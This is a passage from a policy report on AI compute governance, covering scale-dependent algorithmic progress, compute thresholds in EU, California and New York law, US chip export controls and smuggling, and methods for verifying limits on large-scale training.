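The worked example assumes that each year's improvement helps someone with 120 chips as much as someone with 29,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is probably wrong. To explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, they first measured how much each of several inventions saved in a small transformer, the type of model behind current language models. At that scale, all the inventions they tested, including the change from older designs to the transformer, gave a combined saving of less than tenfold.

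Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and an older type of model, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 implies that switching to an early form of transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and amount of data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the gain they could account for, which totalled about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

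If future improvements are of this kind, the fall shown in the table will slow. A method discovered in the fourth year would save less, because earlier methods would already have made the run small. Part of the measured progress might also stop if compute stopped growing. When developers use the same method on larger runs each year, its advantage over the LSTM grows, and this growth counts as progress in the statistics even though nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

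That conclusion extrapolates from experiments that used at most about 10^18 FLOP to training runs tens of thousands of times larger. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, an improvement that better data probably explains more easily than scale does.

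Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also doubts that the effect matters much for recent estimates. He asks how fast AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, which is close to the situation under a cap. He guesses that companies compare this year's methods with last year's, while training compute grows only about threefold over that year. In his hypothetical example, the measured gain is about threefold, and it would still be 2.5-fold if compute had not grown. An estimate that spans a decade of compute growth would be much more inflated. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

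Researchers may also need large experiments to recognise that a new method works. An idea that helps only at 10^25 FLOP looks useless at 10^20. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, though the technique became very important for larger models. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. If finding new methods takes large experiments, small groups would depend on the leaders to find them and let them leak. Improvements in data are an exception, because Patel and Han found their twelvefold saving in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, and anyone can download a public collection of text.

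### How long a lead lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a chip advantage lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models had trailed by two to six months when they came out.

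Other measurements give a longer lag for some abilities. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

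Factors other than chips also affect these lags. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its model is about three months behind a Chinese one. Open-weight developers also learn from closed models and sometimes distil them, so they would probably advance more slowly if a limit stopped the leaders as well. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lead longer.

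More importantly, the developers of these open-weight models are not small groups, so the lag shows how soon anyone can run a model with a given ability, which can be well before anyone with few chips can train one. Some dangers require only running the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A limit on training chips would do little to contain such an ability once the weights were public, so some proposals would also ban new open-weight models.

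### Whether a cap would only store up progress

A common objection to any cap is that it creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that developers put to work all at once when the cap ends. Suppose a rule holds training runs at 10^26 FLOP for three years but lets companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the available hardware would grow about 18-fold over the three years, and methods that improve threefold each year would make it 27 times as effective. When the rule ends, the effective compute of the largest run could jump by a factor of about 475, and developers would have no intermediate models in which to discover problems first.

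Something similar may have happened at OpenAI without any cap. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well the company's models predict text from its own code. Since early 2026, their error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research to a large stock of available compute. gw proposes this as the simple default explanation but has not established it, and AI's growing role in research could also be a cause. If gw is right, OpenAI used up most of its overhang within about half a year.

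According to Lorica, Anthropic makes a related argument against limits on pre-training. It says companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and could use the time to find better ways to train. A limit on the total number of chips would leave less room for a shift to reinforcement learning, which needs chips too. People could still think of better ways to train, but they could run fewer experiments.

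The overhang does not by itself make a cap worse than no cap. Without a cap, developers would have used the same chips and ideas as they arrived, so the jump when the cap ends at most returns them to where they would have been anyway. The overhang would probably also be smaller than the example suggests, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for larger runs and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, would discover fewer methods. A limit on producing chips, rather than on using them in training, would leave no idle hardware to release.

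The suddenness is still a drawback, since a series of small steps gives people more chances to notice a fault before it becomes dangerous. A government could reduce the problem by raising the cap gradually, so that developers put the stored chips and ideas to use over several years. This works only while the cap holds, so the objection is strongest against a cap that collapses, for example because a major country leaves an agreement.

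## Computing thresholds and chip export controls

Governments regulate compute through compute thresholds and export controls, but none has yet capped the amount of compute a developer may use. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The developer can still train larger models as long as it fulfils those duties. Export controls deny chips to particular countries or buyers. Companies not subject to them can buy as many chips as they can pay for.

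### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the three main thresholds. The European Commission (2025) explains that the Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier, that is about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. The FLOP total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold or looks likely to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

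A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can contest the systemic-risk classification by showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original figure is unknown and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous purpose usually takes far less compute than that.

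California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and publish a report with each new model they release.

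The heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the law covers some models that are never released to the public. Only these large developers can be penalized, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

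New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The bill text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the text gives officials no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous.

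| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
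| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Europe's rules, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, SCAI's copy of the Commission's notice.

The American thresholds follow an earlier federal one. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress may also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes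 a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but give the federal government power to block a model.

### Training compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objects to all such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She points to small models that outperform much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out the year before, with about a fifth of the training compute. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, in the training data. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and was trained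 on 3.5 trillion tokens, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Hooker adds that training FLOP don't capture much of what makes a model capable, such as better data and extra computation at inference. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear. When she wrote, no released model was known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold was based on a guess about models that nobody had studied.

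DeepSeek-V3, which appeared a few months later, is perhaps a better example than any of hers. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, which alarmed American investors and officials in January 2025, from V3.

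Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), concede that compute is a crude proxy but defend using a threshold as a first filter. It picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine what precautions they need. A developer can estimate its training compute before the run begins, and outsiders can check that estimate more easily than a claim about abilities. Most companies and nearly all universities are so far below the threshold that they can ignore it.

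This answers Hooker's complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork. It is a less convincing answer for dangerous models that the filter misses. In Europe the Commission can still designate such a model, but California's law has no equivalent. That law covers only models designed for general use, so a specialised tool for designing viruses would escape it at any amount of compute, whereas Biden's order had a lower threshold for that case. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties.

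The gap also widens as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will need less compute than even the European threshold within three years. California's legislators seem to have expected this. They acknowledge in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027.

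Hooker prefers thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the list of regulated companies short, but it would also release older models from scrutiny once newer ones overtook them, even though the older models would be no less dangerous than before. That is acceptable only if the danger comes from whichever models are most advanced at the time, and not from any model that reaches a fixed level of ability.

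### Why chips can be withheld

An export control needs a supplier that can refuse a sale, and the narrow supply chain for AI chips has several, though in different countries. Nvidia in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

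Under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign-made goods need an American licence if their makers used American software or equipment. TSMC uses both, so it can't lawfully make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer without a licence. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese factories therefore use older machines that need several passes to print the same fine patterns, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

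The control is therefore strong, but to maintain it the United States needs the cooperation of other governments whose companies would earn a good deal of money by selling to China.

### American policy towards China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of leading AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered the H800, whose slower links kept it outside the rule. The Bureau extended the rule to cover the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which is far slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is still useful for running trained models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in exchange for 15 per cent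 of the revenue.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The official rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials used to presume that they would refuse a licence, but they now judge applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case.

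The limit applies to a score called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips must score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. AMD's competing MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is well over it, since a B200 scores about 36,000.

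An exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use and that the buyer screens its customers so that no barred party can use the chips remotely. The exporter must also give the Bureau a list of intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Unless the Bureau agrees, a cloud provider may not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the application.

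Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the deal, and it can test a sample instead of every chip. Testing would catch an exporter that shipped faster chips than it had declared, but it can't show where the chips go afterwards or what they compute. To check those things, the rule relies mostly on the buyer's procedures and the Bureau's own checks, which are weak safeguards when the government of the buyer's country has no interest in helping.

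The rule also limits volume. The combined performance of all chips of a given model exported to China may not exceed half the combined performance of those delivered to American customers since the model's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 to China, which together would have nearly half the arithmetic speed of Colossus 2. The limit therefore rises with American sales.

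Other conditions show that the policy is meant to keep American AI ahead. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Keeping American AI ahead is quite different from limiting advanced AI, so a safety advocate can't assume that the same policy serves both aims.

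Congress, by contrast, has been pushing for tighter controls. In July 2026 lawmakers sought to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls when he met Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the push for new limits to a national security scandal at Nvidia, whose leader, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees on 1 December.

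Two days later Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding them to the defense bill. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

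The Bureau already presumes that it will refuse licences for those chips, so the ban might change little at first. It would mainly take the decision away from the president. The Bureau issued the January rule without prior notice or public comment, as the law allows, and could raise the limit to cover Blackwell in the same way. Because one administration can loosen the control so quickly, it is a weak basis for a lasting limit, even if the supply chain makes it enforceable.

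### Smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts successful smuggling directly, so the estimate relies on press reports, online listings and trade data. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the US government stopped H20 sales.

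The median estimated number of smuggled chips would be enough for a training run of nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest one known, if a single developer had them all in one place. But they are probably scattered among many buyers. They also come without the manufacturer's support and are difficult to network into a large cluster.

Court cases show how the smuggling works. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a sham property company to send 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Malaysia. On 8 December the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the same day, Trump announced that H200 sales to China would be allowed with a licence.

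A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the indictment, the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. If the charge is accurate, even on-site inspections can fail when inspectors only count machines. Proposals to build location checks into chips aim to fix this weakness.

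Export controls can also fail when chips are manufactured. Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported officials' estimate that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components of Huawei's Ascend AI chips for intermediaries that hid the real customer. Huawei uses two of these components in each Ascend 910C, so they could have supplied about a million chips. That is several times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a year, although each 910C is slower than an H100.

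### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that the controls slow them down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its being trained with less compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

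Spending figures are consistent with this but harder to interpret. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 23 times what Z.ai spent over a comparable year and 35 times what MiniMax spent. Z.ai and MiniMax are young companies that could not have raised $5 billion even without the controls, so the difference doesn't measure the controls' effect. Lin's complaint is stronger evidence because Alibaba has plenty of money. In early 2025, it announced that it would invest more than $50 billion in computing and AI over three years.

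Critics of the controls reply that the shortage of chips led Chinese developers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower links to comply with the first rule. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips, which reduced the delays caused by the slow links. They also trained largely with 8-bit numbers. The best Chinese open-weight model now trails the American leaders by only about three months on general tests, which suggests that the controls have not kept advanced AI out of China.

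This shows that the controls did not prevent Chinese companies from building strong models, but it is weaker evidence that the controls backfired. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can apply them to many more chips. Chinese developers would have wanted cheaper training even without the controls, and some of their progress came from training on American models' answers, which takes few chips. The controls have also had so many gaps that the short lag is little evidence of what tight controls would do. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, and Chinese companies have since used H20s, smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad.

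The case about domestic chips is stronger. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He had an interest in ending the controls, but Beijing's behaviour partly supports him. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia could still sell them, apparently to protect local manufacturers. Beijing probably would not have done this if it had expected to depend on Nvidia for long.

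China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 export controls, which sped up that effort. The controls also gave Chinese chip designers a protected market while denying them the machines needed to supply it well. Whether the lack of machines hurts them more than the protected market helps depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make without extreme ultraviolet lithography, and outside estimates of that number differ widely.

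On balance, the controls seem to have reduced the number of chips Chinese developers have much more than the quality of their best models. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments and fewer copies of a model running at once, which matters in a contest over who leads. But a delay of a few months in one country does little to keep a dangerous ability from existing anywhere while companies elsewhere continue without a limit. The controls may also make a later agreement to limit compute much harder, because each year they give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off, and the agreement would have to cover that supply chain too.

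## Whether large-scale computing can be monitored

The laws on compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check those figures or to find unreported training runs. Rival governments would want verification before they accepted a limit on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

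According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier has to check both that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. Suppose an agreement bars new training runs above a certain size, and a company reports that it uses one of its data centres only to answer customers' questions. The verifier has to establish that the chips did that work, that the model they ran was a permitted one, that no other chips in the building were doing something else, and that the company has no secret second site. A cheat needs only one of these checks to fail, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, because checks on smaller activities would intrude on far more people.

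### Looking for undeclared data centres

An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so fans, chillers or cooling towers usually stand on its roof or beside it. Epoch AI searches satellite images for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Its analysts estimate the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. They use that to work out how much power the computers can use, and then how much compute the site has, given the likely type of chip. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

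Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger errors. Its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because its analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but show no obvious cooling equipment from above.

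Permits reveal plans for data centres before construction is visible in photographs. Backup generators usually run on diesel and pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists the generators' number and capacity. However, plans change, and many local governments do not publish these permits. Companies sometimes state how many chips a data centre has, but they rarely disclose which AI developer rents them.

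The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests such public information at two sites. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered 15. It removed some after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

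In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. Epoch AI also tends to start from a news story or a company announcement. Its survey covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the largest American sites. But a research institute can find this much from public sources partly because most owners are not hiding their sites.

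Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask in *How to Catch a GPU* how small a data centre can be before these methods fail. They cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. The last column of the table shows how much computation each site could do in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

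| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

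A site with 10,000 H100s could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 need only about 2 megawatts, so a satellite search of this kind would probably have missed them. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

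Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run constantly. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, a number inspectors could plausibly visit. At 0.1 megawatts the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and a load that small would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

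### Following the chips

Chips can also be traced through sales records, which avoids the problem of recognising buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Epoch AI says the owners of the remaining 3.4 million include smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

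A sales record shows who bought a chip, but the chip may have moved since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than watching data centres, though they would do both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that secret data centres may be hard to find and that distributed training will let many small ones act as a single large one. Chips are also closer to the activity that a rule would govern, and so few companies make them that monitoring can begin at the factory.

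Tracking has to start with the chips that already exist. Owners would declare them, and inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Monitoring of new chips would begin as they left the factory. If that monitoring worked perfectly, Koopmanschap and Barten note, the search for hidden chips would cover only those made before the agreement began.

Inspections need no new technology, but they require access that states are reluctant to give. The dummy servers in the New York smuggling indictment suggest that counting servers is also not enough. Baker and colleagues propose giving each chip a hard-to-fake identity and tracking a random sample from manufacture to destruction.

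A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply received after two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but not nearer. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

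The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Existing chips are probably not secure enough, so this approach would need new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. It could reveal only a rough location, which a government might accept more readily than foreign inspectors, but it doesn't show what the chip computes.

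Whistleblowers can report violations that instruments miss, and a programme to protect and reward them could start quickly. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose its staff carefully. With 30 people who each had a 0.1 per cent chance of talking, the probability would fall to about 3 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

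### How much computing would stay out of sight

The most specific estimates come from Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China on AI chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the project thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. The project also estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side competently.

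Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly a million untraced chips would be about 5 per cent of the total. The figure comes from public information, and governments with access to companies' records could presumably trace more of the chips.

Even a small share of chips can do a lot of computing. The 1.5 per cent that Plan A might miss is about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If they were as fast as H100s and one project controlled them all, they could in 100 days do twice the work of the largest known training run. In Plan A's scenario, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 0.1 per cent of those would be 200,000, about as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025.

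A hidden project of this size would be far behind open projects with a hundred or a thousand times as much compute. So monitoring could plausibly stop anyone from secretly taking the lead, but it could not ensure that nobody trains a model as capable as the best ones of 2025. Tracking 98.5 per cent of the chips is not enough if such a model is already dangerous.

Hidden chips could also be more useful when combined with declared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a group might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run on monitored chips. It suggests that inspectors review the code and methods of declared training runs as well as their size.

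### Telling training from inference

An agreement might let companies keep running their existing models but bar large new training runs. A verifier would then have to tell the two activities apart without learning the companies' secrets. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because much of it consists of running the model.

Software can sort computing jobs by their use of power, memory and network links. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. If they mistook one in twenty other jobs for AI training, a check of 10,000 such jobs would produce 500 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who try to fool them. In one small experiment, a training run drew power in a pattern that traced the outline of a reclining man, so a determined operator could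 probably disguise a training run's power record.

**Limits on data flow** rely on the fact that training a model moves far more data between groups of chips than answering questions does. In ordinary training, each group works on part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results and repeat this exchange throughout the run. A model that answers questions mostly sends and receives text, which is very little data.

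By rough estimates, a rack of AI chips can exchange about 4 terabytes per second with other racks over the network used for training, while text inference needs only a few megabytes per second. One full set of changes to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. If inspectors removed the training network and limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, sending that terabyte would take 28 hours instead of a quarter of a second. Scher and Thiergart think that such a limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, and that inspectors would not need to see any code.

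A limit this strict would probably affect text services only slightly, but it would hinder models that take in or produce video. The simple calculation might also overstate how much the limit would slow training. Some training methods exchange data rarely and compress it heavily, and a rough extrapolation from one of them gives a slowdown of about ten times. Nobody has published a test of such methods with the thousands of separate groups that a frontier run would need.

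Inspectors could also erase each rack's memory periodically to keep changes to a model from building up there. In an early test by Amodo Design, an engineering firm, a provable erasure took about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unerased. Leaving out the storage drives might bring the time below an hour.

**Re-running random samples** checks whether a declared job really gave the declared result. The company keeps a record of what went into each job and what came out, and the verifier picks some jobs and repeats them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that the verifier does not have to rely on the company's account. If a fraction f of the jobs breaks the rule and the verifier checks n of them at random, then

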